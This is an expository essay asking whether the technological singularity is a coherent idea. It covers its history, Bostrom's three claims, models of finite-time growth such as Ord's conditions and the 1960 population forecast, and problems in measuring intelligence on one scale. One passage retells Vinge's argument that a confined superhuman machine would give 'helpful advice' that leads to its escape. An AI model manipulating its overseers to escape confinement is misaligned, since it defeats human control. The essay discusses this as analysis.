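# Whether the technological singularity is a coherent idea, and what that means for speculation about AI's future

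## What people have meant by "the singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, starts to improve at a runaway pace, overtakes human intelligence, or changes the world so much that nobody living beforehand could have foreseen the result. Writers have used the word for each of these, and often for all of them at once. The idea goes back to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s. It spread through science fiction and futurism from the 1980s on, and much of today's argument about how fast AI will advance still relies on it.

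In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) looks back on a study of the singularity that began in 2009. He reports that published accounts disagreed about what would cause it, what would follow from it, how long it would take, whether the superior minds would be machines or enhanced humans, and whether it had happened before. Critics had attacked the idea for years, but Eden's group could not work out which arguments they were attacking. Because the accounts differed so much, he thought it fair to doubt that the idea was coherent, though he later came to think that the careful versions share a core.

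Doubt about whether the singularity is a coherent idea matters because people have based forecasts, warnings and hopes about AI on it. If the idea is confused, some of those may be too.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a graphed quantity tends towards infinity and the equation stops giving useful answers. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* connects this with the black hole, where, in theoretical models, all the mass is squeezed into a vanishingly small volume at the center. Nobody outside a black hole can observe what happens inside it. The word therefore suggests both a curve that shoots upward and a region that outsiders can't observe, and different authors have emphasized different meanings.

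John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first modern computers, seems to have been the first to apply the word to technology, though the evidence is second-hand. After von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled in a published tribute a conversation they had about the accelerating progress of technology and how it was changing human life. Ulam wrote that the acceleration appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form (quoted in Walsh, 2016, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*). In that sentence Ulam gives no date and no mechanism beyond the acceleration, and he doesn't mention thinking machines.

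In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for the singularity, though he didn't use that term. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

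Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence, first in a short 1983 column for the magazine *Omni* and then at length for a NASA symposium ten years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he did not think AI was the only route. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

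Vinge expected sudden change because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running such experiments much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals, and would create still more intelligent minds even faster. Vinge offered this only as the best analogy he could see. It gives some reason to expect a large difference between those minds and ours, but it doesn't show how fast progress would be.

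He also reported, as neither Ulam nor Good had, that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached a point in the near future beyond which they could not know what would happen.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He argued that the computing power a dollar buys had grown exponentially for decades, and he saw the same acceleration across the history of technology and of life. By extending these trends, he put the singularity at around 2045, a date he kept in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. His singularity happens largely to people, who merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves. It is also comparatively gentle. In *Talk for Accelerating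 Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff", a transition that lasts years and whose beginning and end might be open to debate. A "hard takeoff" might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning.

These authors were describing different events. A century in which human engineers invented things faster and faster, with no machine ever matching them, would fit what Ulam reported. Vinge said it would not be his singularity, because superhuman intelligence was "the essence" of it, and without that the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. An ultraintelligent machine that kept its designers informed of its plans would fit Good's prediction, but Vinge thought that no such machine would remain humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Eden complains that, depending on the author, the word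 can stand for one of the greatest threats to human existence, in which machines surpass people, or for humanity's greatest triumph, in which people surpass their own limits.

Writers often assign one meaning to each author. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, a draft book chapter, associates accelerating technological change with Kurzweil, a limit on people's ability to predict the future with Vinge, and an intelligence explosion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who took up Good's idea in the 1990s. The list of meanings is good, but the attribution is too neat, at least for Vinge, whose 1993 essay includes runaway progress and superhuman minds as well as the limit on prediction.

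### Bostrom's three claims

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify the idea by asking clever people to criticise one version of it, Vinge's. Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people, 13 sent comments, Vinge replied, and a two-week debate on a mailing list followed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people had been using the word for at least three distinct things. *Verticality* is the claim that technological progress will at some point become so fast that its curve looks nearly vertical. *Superintelligence* is the claim that greater-than-human minds will exist. *Unpredictability* is the claim that people today can know almost nothing about what will happen beyond some point. Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe all three claims but had not made clear which were part of the definition. If progress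 became nearly vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people had predicted the result rather well, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom granted that this was a question about words, but he wanted it settled so that people would stop talking past one another.

Vinge answered by narrowing his concept to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He now treated verticality as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He conceded that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. He liked the metaphor because it suggested a place where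 a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

In the posts collected as Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson had already complained that many people expected a huge and rapid upheaval, but hardly any two of them agreed on what it would be or why to expect it. He now concluded that Vinge just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's more dramatic opinions, about how soon and how fast, were not part of the concept. This is a little unfair to Vinge, since his second point does partly specify what kind of change to expect. But Hanson had reason to be frustrated, because he wanted a thesis to test, and the bolder the thesis was, the less Vinge wanted to defend it as part of the definition.

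Bostrom's division has remained more useful than the debate around it, because each claim can be true or false without the others. Walsh, a computer scientist, accepted superintelligence but doubted verticality, for example. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought a runaway improbable.

Each of the three ideas has a stricter version in the later literature. Verticality becomes the mathematical claim that some measure of progress follows a formula that reaches infinity at a finite date. Superintelligence becomes Good's intelligence explosion when it comes about because AI systems rapidly improve AI systems. Unpredictability becomes the claim that prediction has a limit, and the strength of that claim depends on how much lies beyond the limit.

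### Superintelligence and self-improvement

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. This is close to Good's definition, which has "all" instead of "nearly all", and it is much more demanding than being better than people at chess or at writing software. Vinge's phrase, "greater than human intelligence", is less demanding. He also distinguished two ways to meet it. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human one that runs much faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. To show that speed alone might not produce a better kind of mind, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

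Good expected machines to pull ahead through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, those systems do the next round of research, and so on. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round also speeds up the next, so that capability rises very fast. Good moved from the first idea to the second in a single sentence, but that step needs its own argument. Walsh gives the example of a machine that improves itself by half of its original ability in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on forever, without ever reaching twice its original ability. Good's premise that a sufficiently clever machine could design a better one holds in every round, yet there is no explosion. Whether an explosion would happen in the real world depends on how large the gains are and how long each round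 takes.

### What it would take for the idea to be coherent

A concept can be called coherent because it is free of contradiction, because it is definite enough that one could tell whether it applies, or because its parts fit together well enough to count as one concept. The singularity might be coherent in one of these senses but not in another.

A class in which every pupil scores above the class average cannot exist, because the description contradicts itself. An account of the singularity may also contradict itself if it declares the future beyond the singularity unknowable and then describes that future. Vinge did both in one essay, calling that future unknowable but also sketching a later world in which human-level minds serve as components of greater ones. Whether he contradicted himself depends on how strictly he meant "unknowable".

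A horoscope that promises "a significant change" in the coming month lacks definite application. The promise doesn't contradict itself, but either a new job or a new haircut would fulfil it, so no month could show it to be false. Unclear boundaries alone don't cause this problem. "Bald" is a usable word even though some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, because there are plenty of clear cases on both sides.

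People have disagreed about whether the singularity has already happened, which ought to be clear, so the term needs a better definition. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan argued that it had "happened already" as far as superhuman beings and achievements go, because large firms make things that no single mind can grasp by linking people through language, money, writing and law. Vinge recalled that a man in the audience at a 1982 AI conference dated one version of the event to some centuries ago.

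Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, a message to a mailing list, argued that defining the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless makes it relative to the observer, a difficulty specific to this definition. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, no singularity would occur for him, even if computing power exploded around him.

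"The singularity" may be a single name for several different things, as "jade" is. Buyers treated jade as one stone for centuries, but the name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. Both are real and clearly defined, but it would be a mistake to analyse a piece of one and draw conclusions about the other. Someone who takes evidence of accelerating economic growth as evidence that superintelligence is near, or that the future can't be predicted, may be making the same mistake.

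If the singularity fails one of these tests, the consequences for claims about AI that rely on it depend on which test it fails. If the idea is contradictory, the event cannot occur, so any forecast of it is false. If the idea is indefinite, forecasts of it cannot be checked. If several ideas share the name, a claim may still stand once its author says which of them it depends on.

Vinge's argument about confinement is an example. He held that nobody could safely lock up a superhuman machine and still use its answers. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Whether or not the argument is sound, it requires only a fast and clever mind, not a curve that runs to infinity. Because it predicts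 what such a mind would do, it would fail if nothing could be predicted beyond the singularity. His forecast that developments once thought a million years off would likely arrive within the next century, however, has little support without runaway progress.

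## The mathematical sense: growth that reaches infinity in finite time

In the strict version of Bostrom's verticality, the growth formula has a finite-time singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity at a date one can calculate in advance. Most growth that people call explosive has no such date, however steep it looks on a graph. Vinge never meant that anything would become infinite at his singularity.

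### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Let A be whatever is growing, such as a population, the speed of computers or the capability of AI systems (supposing that one number can express it). Let dA/dt be the speed at which A changes. Exponential growth follows the rule

dA/dt = kA

where k is a constant, so A grows in proportion to its present size. The solution is A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is always 0.693/k. If k is 10% a year, A doubles about every seven years, whether it is large or small. Any given value is a finite number of doublings away. Infinity is infinitely many doublings away, and at seven years each they never end, so an exponential is finite at every date.

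An exponential has no other special point either. Its graph seems to have a knee, where a nearly flat line becomes nearly vertical, but the knee's position depends on the graph's scale. Waiting seven years has the same effect on the curve as doubling the graph's height, so every part of the curve has the same shape. An observer at any date would see a flat past and a steep future. Anyone who derives a date for the singularity from an exponential trend, as Kurzweil did with 2045, therefore has to decide separately which level of A counts.

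Real exponentials run into limits sooner or later. Logistic growth includes a ceiling, K:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

When A is at 1% of the ceiling, its growth rate is still 99% of k, and an observer could hardly tell the curve from an exponential. Halfway up, the growth rate has fallen to half of k, and near the ceiling growth almost stops. The curve is S-shaped, and biologists have found that it fits the growth of a fruit fly population in a milk bottle reasonably well.

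In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises. The simplest rule is

dA/dt = kA²

Suppose an exponential and a hyperbolic quantity both start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year. After five years the exponential one has reached 1.65 and the hyperbolic one 2. After nine years they are at 2.46 and 10, and after nine years and eleven months at about 2.7 and 120. At ten years the exponential one is still at about 2.7, and the hyperbolic one is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

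### Where the infinity comes from

The easiest way to see why is to follow 1/A instead of A. If dA/dt = kA², then 1/A falls at the constant speed k, because its rate of change is −(1/A²) × kA² = −k. So 1/A is a straight line sloping downwards:

1/A = 1/A₀ − kt

Because 1/A falls in a straight line, it reaches zero at time 1/(kA₀), and A becomes infinite. In the example, this takes ten years.

The same method works for the more general rule dA/dt = kA^p, where the power p is the growth exponent. If p is above 1, the quantity 1/A^(p−1) falls in a straight line at speed (p−1)k, and it reaches zero at time

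T = 1 / ((p−1) k A₀^(p−1))

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) derives the same date. Since kA₀^(p−1) is the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1 divided by the product of p−1 and that rate. For something that now grows by 10% a year, that is ten years if p is 2, a hundred years if p is 1.1 and a thousand years if p is 1.01. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the time left is infinite. A small error in p can therefore move the date by centuries.

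For AI, p could rise above 1 if machines took over the work of improving machines. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) models AI's growth rate as proportional to the intelligence of the engineer. As long as the engineers are human, their intelligence is constant and AI grows exponentially. Once AI matches them and takes over, A appears twice in the rule, as the thing improved and as the improver, so p jumps from 1 to 2. In Kendiukhov's example, which uses numbers chosen only for illustration, computing power doubles every 18 months and people start out 100 times more capable than machines. The machines catch up after ten years, and A becomes infinite a little over two years later. Those two years depend heavily on the jump to 2. If p rose only to 1.1, with the same growth rate at the handover, A would become infinite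 almost 22 years after the handover.

### Ord's condition

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion use a power of A in this way, largely because it is convenient. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what happens under other rules. He writes the general rule as dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive, so that growth never stalls. Climbing a small step dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as walking a short distance takes the distance divided by the speed. The time to climb all the way to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

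T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

There is a finite-time singularity if and only if the integral converges, meaning that its value is finite. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral converges exactly when p is above 1, which agrees with the calculation above.

Among powers of A, everything that outgrows an exponential also reaches infinity at a finite date, and it is tempting to think that this is always so. Ord's counterexample is

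dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A needs infinite time to become infinite, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. Solving the equation shows that log A grows exponentially, so A is an exponential of an exponential. If log A starts at 1, then after ten units of time A is a number with more than 9,500 digits.

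| Rule for dA/dt | Kind of growth | Doubling time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| kA(1 − A/K) | Logistic | Lengthens until A can no longer double | No |
| kA | Exponential | Constant | No |
| kA log A | Double exponential | Shrinks towards zero | No |
| kA^p, with p above 1 | Hyperbolic | Shrinks towards zero, by the same ratio each time | Yes |

The gap between the last two rows is narrow. Squaring the logarithm, to give A(log A)², brings the singularity back. Ord nevertheless thinks that A log A could arise in practice. If A is the number of AI researchers, and having more colleagues to learn from raises each one's productivity in proportion to log A, the result is A log A. He later found that Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the technological singularity, had made much the same argument in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil preferred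 this rule because it avoids the infinity, and thus thought a mathematical singularity unlikely.

### Improvement in rounds

These equations treat growth as continuous, with every gain immediately feeding further growth. But in AI research, people or machines have to design a better system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and including it changes the mathematics a good deal.

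If A starts at 2 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite after half a unit of time. Suppose improvement instead comes in rounds of one unit each, and each round adds A² to A. A is then 6 after the first round, followed by 42, 1,806, and 3,263,442. These numbers grow very fast, but each is finite, and only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Rounds of a fixed length therefore can't produce a singularity, whatever finite amount each one adds.

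The singularity disappears because of the delay between making an improvement and benefiting from it, and this delay can exist even if the industry doesn't wait for the end of a round. Hundreds of teams work in parallel, and their improvements arrive in a nearly steady stream, but each improvement can still take time to bring benefits. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses continuous models with delayed feedback and proves that any fixed delay, however short, prevents A from becoming infinite.

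So a singularity requires rounds that keep getting shorter, and Ord proves exactly how much shorter. A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times, added up over infinitely many rounds, have a finite sum
- the gains, added up over the same rounds, grow without bound.

A process that easily meets one condition still has no singularity if it fails the other. Suppose the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, at just over two units of time, it has 620 digits. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite sum, so there is no singularity. In a second process, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01, which is hardly any shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. The durations now have a finite sum of about 100.6, while the gains still add up without bound, so A becomes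 infinite at that time. When 99% of that time has passed, A has risen by only about 460.

Ord uses a pair of cases like this to show how sharp the conditions are. They also show that we can infer little about a process's speed from the fact that it has a singularity. Anyone living through these two processes would call the first explosive and might not notice the second until almost the end.

Bellina and colleagues go further and argue that singularities are a by-product of continuous mathematics and that real systems, being discrete, do not have them. This is right for the models they study, whose steps all have the same length, but not for discrete processes in general. In the main model of Li and colleagues, improvements arrive one at a time, at random intervals that tend to shorten as A grows, and A is still certain to become infinite in finite time whenever p is above 1. Because the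 intervals are random, the date when this happens is not fixed in advance.

### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which the generation times do shrink fast enough. As Ord retells it, computers double in speed every two years until AI systems running on them take over the work of making them faster. The first doubling takes these systems 24 months. They then run twice as fast, so the second takes 12 months, the third 6, the fourth 3, and so on. The sum 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + ... is 48 months, so after four years the systems have completed infinitely many doublings and computers are infinitely fast.

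This example leaves out a lot, including that each doubling of computer speed has taken more researchers and more money than the one before. It also assumes that a round can take a day, then a second, then a billionth of a second. Suppose everything else holds, but no doubling can take less than a month because someone has to make the new chips.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Month, without a minimum | Month, with a one-month minimum |
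|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| 18 | 262,144 | just under 48 | 59.5 |

The one-month minimum doesn't affect the first five doublings. The sixth takes a month instead of three weeks, so computers are 64 times as fast as at the start after 47.5 months. From then on, their speed doubles every month. This growth is exponential, so their speed is still finite at month 48.

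Progress is still fast without the singularity. One doubling a month is a 4,096-fold increase a year, compared with about 1.4-fold at the start of the example.

Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Some improvements to AI, such as changes to the software around a model, take seconds to try, but on their own they soon yield little. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. Automation might shorten all of these times a great deal, but not to near zero. He sketches a plausible course in which AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As machines take over and the rounds get shorter, progress speeds up and resembles a hyperbola, but only until the rounds can't get any shorter. It then settles into a much faster exponential and finally levels off.

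### Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of a finite-time singularity was about human population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a formula in which world population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

They doubted that the logistic curve suited human beings. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so each fly does worse as their number rises. People can communicate and cooperate, and the authors thought that a larger population might therefore be better at overcoming natural hazards. They let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

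N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

which corresponds to a growth exponent p of about 2.01. It typically came within about 7% of the estimates.

Von Foerster and his co-authors were partly joking. Their date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, and the day they picked was von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), published on the day itself. The forecast was also conditional. Population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and they wanted people to prevent this by having little more than two children per family.

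For the start of 2020 the formula gives 179 billion divided by 6.87^0.99, or about 27 billion people. The actual number that year was 7.8 billion. The formula was already too high in 2000, when it gave 6.9 billion and there were about 6 billion people. But it had done well for longer than one might expect. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of the formula in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) has it falling behind from around 1993. The two curves were so close in those years that the disagreement hardly matters.

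The growth rates show the failure much earlier. Under hyperbolic growth the rate keeps rising, and the formula put it at about 1.5% in 1963, 3% in 1994 and 14% in 2020. The real rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963 and then declined, so the mechanism behind the forecast had broken down within a few years of publication. The failure didn't appear in the population total until the 1990s, because the real rate had started well above the formula's and kept the total on or ahead of schedule until then.

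To explain why the forecast broke down, experts cited in Vesti.bg's *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, say that population had grown because medicine, sanitation and better food supplies let more children survive, not because people were having more of them. Once fewer children died, and as contraception and city life spread, parents chose smaller families. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the forecast was right about the past but wrong about the future. Nobody could have predicted the parents' response from two thousand years of population totals, because the conditions that prompted it were absent for most of that period.

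### Dates that move

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026," the 1960 forecast, tests how stable its date is. It calculates that Charlemagne, with the population figures available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It puts its own accuracy at about ten years. The errors shrink mostly because the date was getting closer. Charlemagne was more than 1,200 years from it and Napoleon a little over 200, so as a share of the time remaining, the error falls only from about a quarter to about a seventh, and it does not fall at all between Napoleon and 1960. Li and colleagues prove something similar for their random model of AI progress. Even an observer who knew every parameter exactly would not become more certain about the remaining time, relative to its length, as the singularity approached.

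Bellina and colleagues later fitted a hyperbola to world population from 1000 to 2020, which moved the singularity to 2084. The data used in 1960 ended 69 years before the predicted singularity, and with 62 more years of data it was still 64 years away. Part of the change comes from method, since they used a different set of population estimates, fixed p at 2 and made the curve pass through the 2020 population, which is a reason for even less confidence in such dates. Their statistical margin of error was 0.6 years, but the date had moved by almost a hundred times that.

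Bellina and colleagues found the same instability elsewhere. Other researchers had fitted a hyperbola to the rate of major events in the history of life and technology and put its singularity in 2027. Bellina and colleagues refitted the same list of events and got 2016, which had already passed when they published. For world economic output they got 2048, whereas an earlier estimate for output per person was 2005. A good fit doesn't establish the date either. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the 1960 formula, and points out that a singularity around 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well with a slightly different exponent.

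### Can anything real become infinite?

A simpler objection to all these formulas is that nothing in nature becomes infinite. Kurzweil raised it in the 2003 exchange that Ord cites, saying he could not easily see how a finite world would yield unlimited knowledge or computation. The objection refutes, without any data, a prediction that there will literally be infinitely many people or infinitely fast computers on a given date. Unlike population and computing speed, a few quantities that A might measure can harmlessly become infinite. For example, the average time between a machine's errors becomes infinite when the machine stops making errors.

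Ord replies that he isn't sure anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Exponential growth can't go on forever in a finite world either, but biologists can still use it to describe bacteria in their first hours in a dish. A hyperbola can likewise describe part of a process well and fail later. Because it is so steep towards the end, it might hold only briefly and still cover an enormous range of capability. Ord compares this with physics, where a singularity in a model is a sign that the model must break down somewhere and that something it leaves out must take over.

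He is right that a model can be useful without holding everywhere. The 1960 formula puts the first human being some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, yet it described the two thousand years it was fitted to well. But this reply undermines one reason for defining a singularity by infinity. Kendiukhov likes that definition because a quantity on its way to infinity passes every level, so there is no need to argue over which level of machine intelligence should count. He also accepts that real AI could never reach infinity. So AI might not pass every level, and whether it reaches any particular one depends on where the growth stops, which the formula does not include.

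Researchers also disagree about what the date of a singularity means if growth never actually becomes infinite. Kendiukhov quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that a singularity in a model foreshadows an abrupt change of regime in the real system. Bellina and colleagues see practically no connection between the date of the singularity and the date of the slowdown, because their models leave out whatever will eventually slow growth down. The population forecast supports them. The change of regime began in the 1960s, more than sixty years before the predicted singularity, and it was a gradual decline in births that nobody could have dated from the formula. Ord's more modest claim, that a hyperbolic model must fail at some point before its singularity, is consistent with this case, but it leaves open whether the curve will first rise a millionfold or, like world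 population since 1960, less than triple.

Mathematically, a finite-time singularity is consistent and definite, because Ord's integral determines whether any given formula has one. It is much less definite as a description of the world, because whether the integral converges depends on how f behaves as A goes to infinity. Two rules can agree on every value of A that anyone has measured, yet only one of them may lead to a singularity. Even rising growth rates are weak evidence of a singularity. Ord imagines a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month forever, capability would outgrow every exponential but still be finite at every date.

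## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

Anyone who says that an AI system's capability grew by 10% in a month is treating capability like weight. A 66-kilogram person weighs 10% more than a 60-kilogram person, and converting both weights to pounds doesn't change that. The ratio between two temperatures, however, changes between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second number is double the first only in Celsius. The growth equations need A to be a quantity like weight. It isn't obvious that intelligence is like that, or that it is a single quantity at all.

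### Order, ratios and dimensions

An intelligence explosion requires at least an ordering of minds, so that it makes sense to call one smarter than another. A growth rate also requires a scale on which "twice as smart" means something. An ordering doesn't provide that scale, just as the finishing order of a race shows who was fastest but not by how much.

If intelligence consists of several abilities that can vary separately, we may not even be able to rank systems by it. Suppose a specialist AI system scores 90 at writing software and 40 at designing experiments, while an all-rounder scores 60 at both. If the two skills count equally, the specialist ranks higher, with an average of 65 to the all-rounder's 60. If designing experiments counts three times as much, the specialist's average drops to 52.5 and it ranks lower. Some rankings are still possible, because a system that beat the all-rounder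 at both skills would rank higher under any weighting.

Ord notes that many people recognise the disagreement over what intelligence is, but far fewer recognise the problem of assigning numbers to it. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide what number to give each one.

### The same progress on three scales

That decision can make a singularity appear or disappear. For example, the hyperbolic quantity A discussed earlier starts at 1 and becomes infinite after ten years. The table also gives its logarithm, which rises by 1 whenever A rises tenfold, and a score with a maximum of 100, calculated as 100 × (1 − 1/A).

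| Year | A | Logarithm of A | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 50 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 90 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 2 | 99 |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 3 | 99.9 |
| 10 | infinite | infinite | 100 |

All three columns describe the same machines at the same dates and rank them in the same order. The logarithm rises much more slowly than A, but it still becomes infinite in year ten. The score rises by exactly ten points every year, so it doesn't accelerate, and in year ten it reaches full marks rather than infinity.

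Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Similar measures have a singularity at the same date or not at all, so a researcher can look for one using either A or its logarithm. The growth exponent p does depend on the measure. If p is 2 for A, it is 1.5 for A², though both measures give the same date for the singularity.

The choice between a quantity and its logarithm matters more for growth without a singularity. The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, so intelligence can grow exponentially on one scale but only linearly on another. Walsh raises this as a quibble, then sets it aside by defining the singularity as the time when measured intelligence increases exponentially on an "appropriate and reasonable scale". He doesn't say what makes a scale appropriate, so his definition doesn't settle whether a given history contains a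 singularity.

In chess, the choice of scale affects how fast progress appears to be. Players are usually rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one and an 800-point lead about a hundred to one. The ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, and some researchers conclude that progress in chess has been only linear. Ord points out that the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, so the same researchers could have called progress exponential.

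Physicists have found singularities that depend on the choice of scale. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one singularity at the center and another at the edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the edge came from the coordinates he had used. Ord suggests that some singularities in AI capability would also depend on the choice of scale. For example, when a machine stops making errors, its average time between errors becomes infinite, but its accuracy only reaches 100%.

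In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a chess program whose skill, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. The alternative measure 1/(1 − I) becomes infinite at perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a perfect player seems a thousand times better than one at 0.001, not infinitely better. That may be right for chess, but the intuition doesn't apply everywhere. A surgeon whose success rate rises from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point but has 90% fewer failures.

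A claim that depends only on order and dates holds or fails regardless of the scale used. An example is "By 2035, one AI system will outperform every human on every task on this list", because a new scale would change the scores of the machine and the humans but not their order. The claim that a machine is superintelligent is nearly of this kind, but it requires the machine to exceed the best humans by *far*, and "far" needs a unit. Time could provide one, for example if the machine had to do in a day what takes the best human a year.

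Some claims about acceleration also remain valid. Ord considers a case in which AI research makes as much progress each year as human researchers alone would make in a decade. This comparison uses only the dates at which AI reaches given levels, so it doesn't depend on the numbers assigned to those levels. However, nobody can observe how fast human researchers would have progressed without AI.

### What the candidate measures leave out

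IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by their actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120 (Legg and Hutter, *Universal Intelligence*, 2007). Psychologists have since dropped mental age, which never made sense for adults, and now fit scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. A modern IQ therefore gives a person's position in a group, and someone with an IQ of 150 isn't one and a half times as intelligent as the average person. On that bell curve, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and a machine that outscored everyone would have no definite IQ.

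IQ tests also rely on the assumption that the test-taker isn't a collection of programs written for the test, which is safe for people but not for computers. In the 1960s, Evans wrote a program that solved the geometric analogies found in such tests. François Chollet says in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that in such cases the developers are the ones solving the problems.

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any machine. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

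Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be anything from a coin-guessing game to a simulated world. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, between 0 and 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low Υ because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward does better, since it can learn a little in almost any environment.

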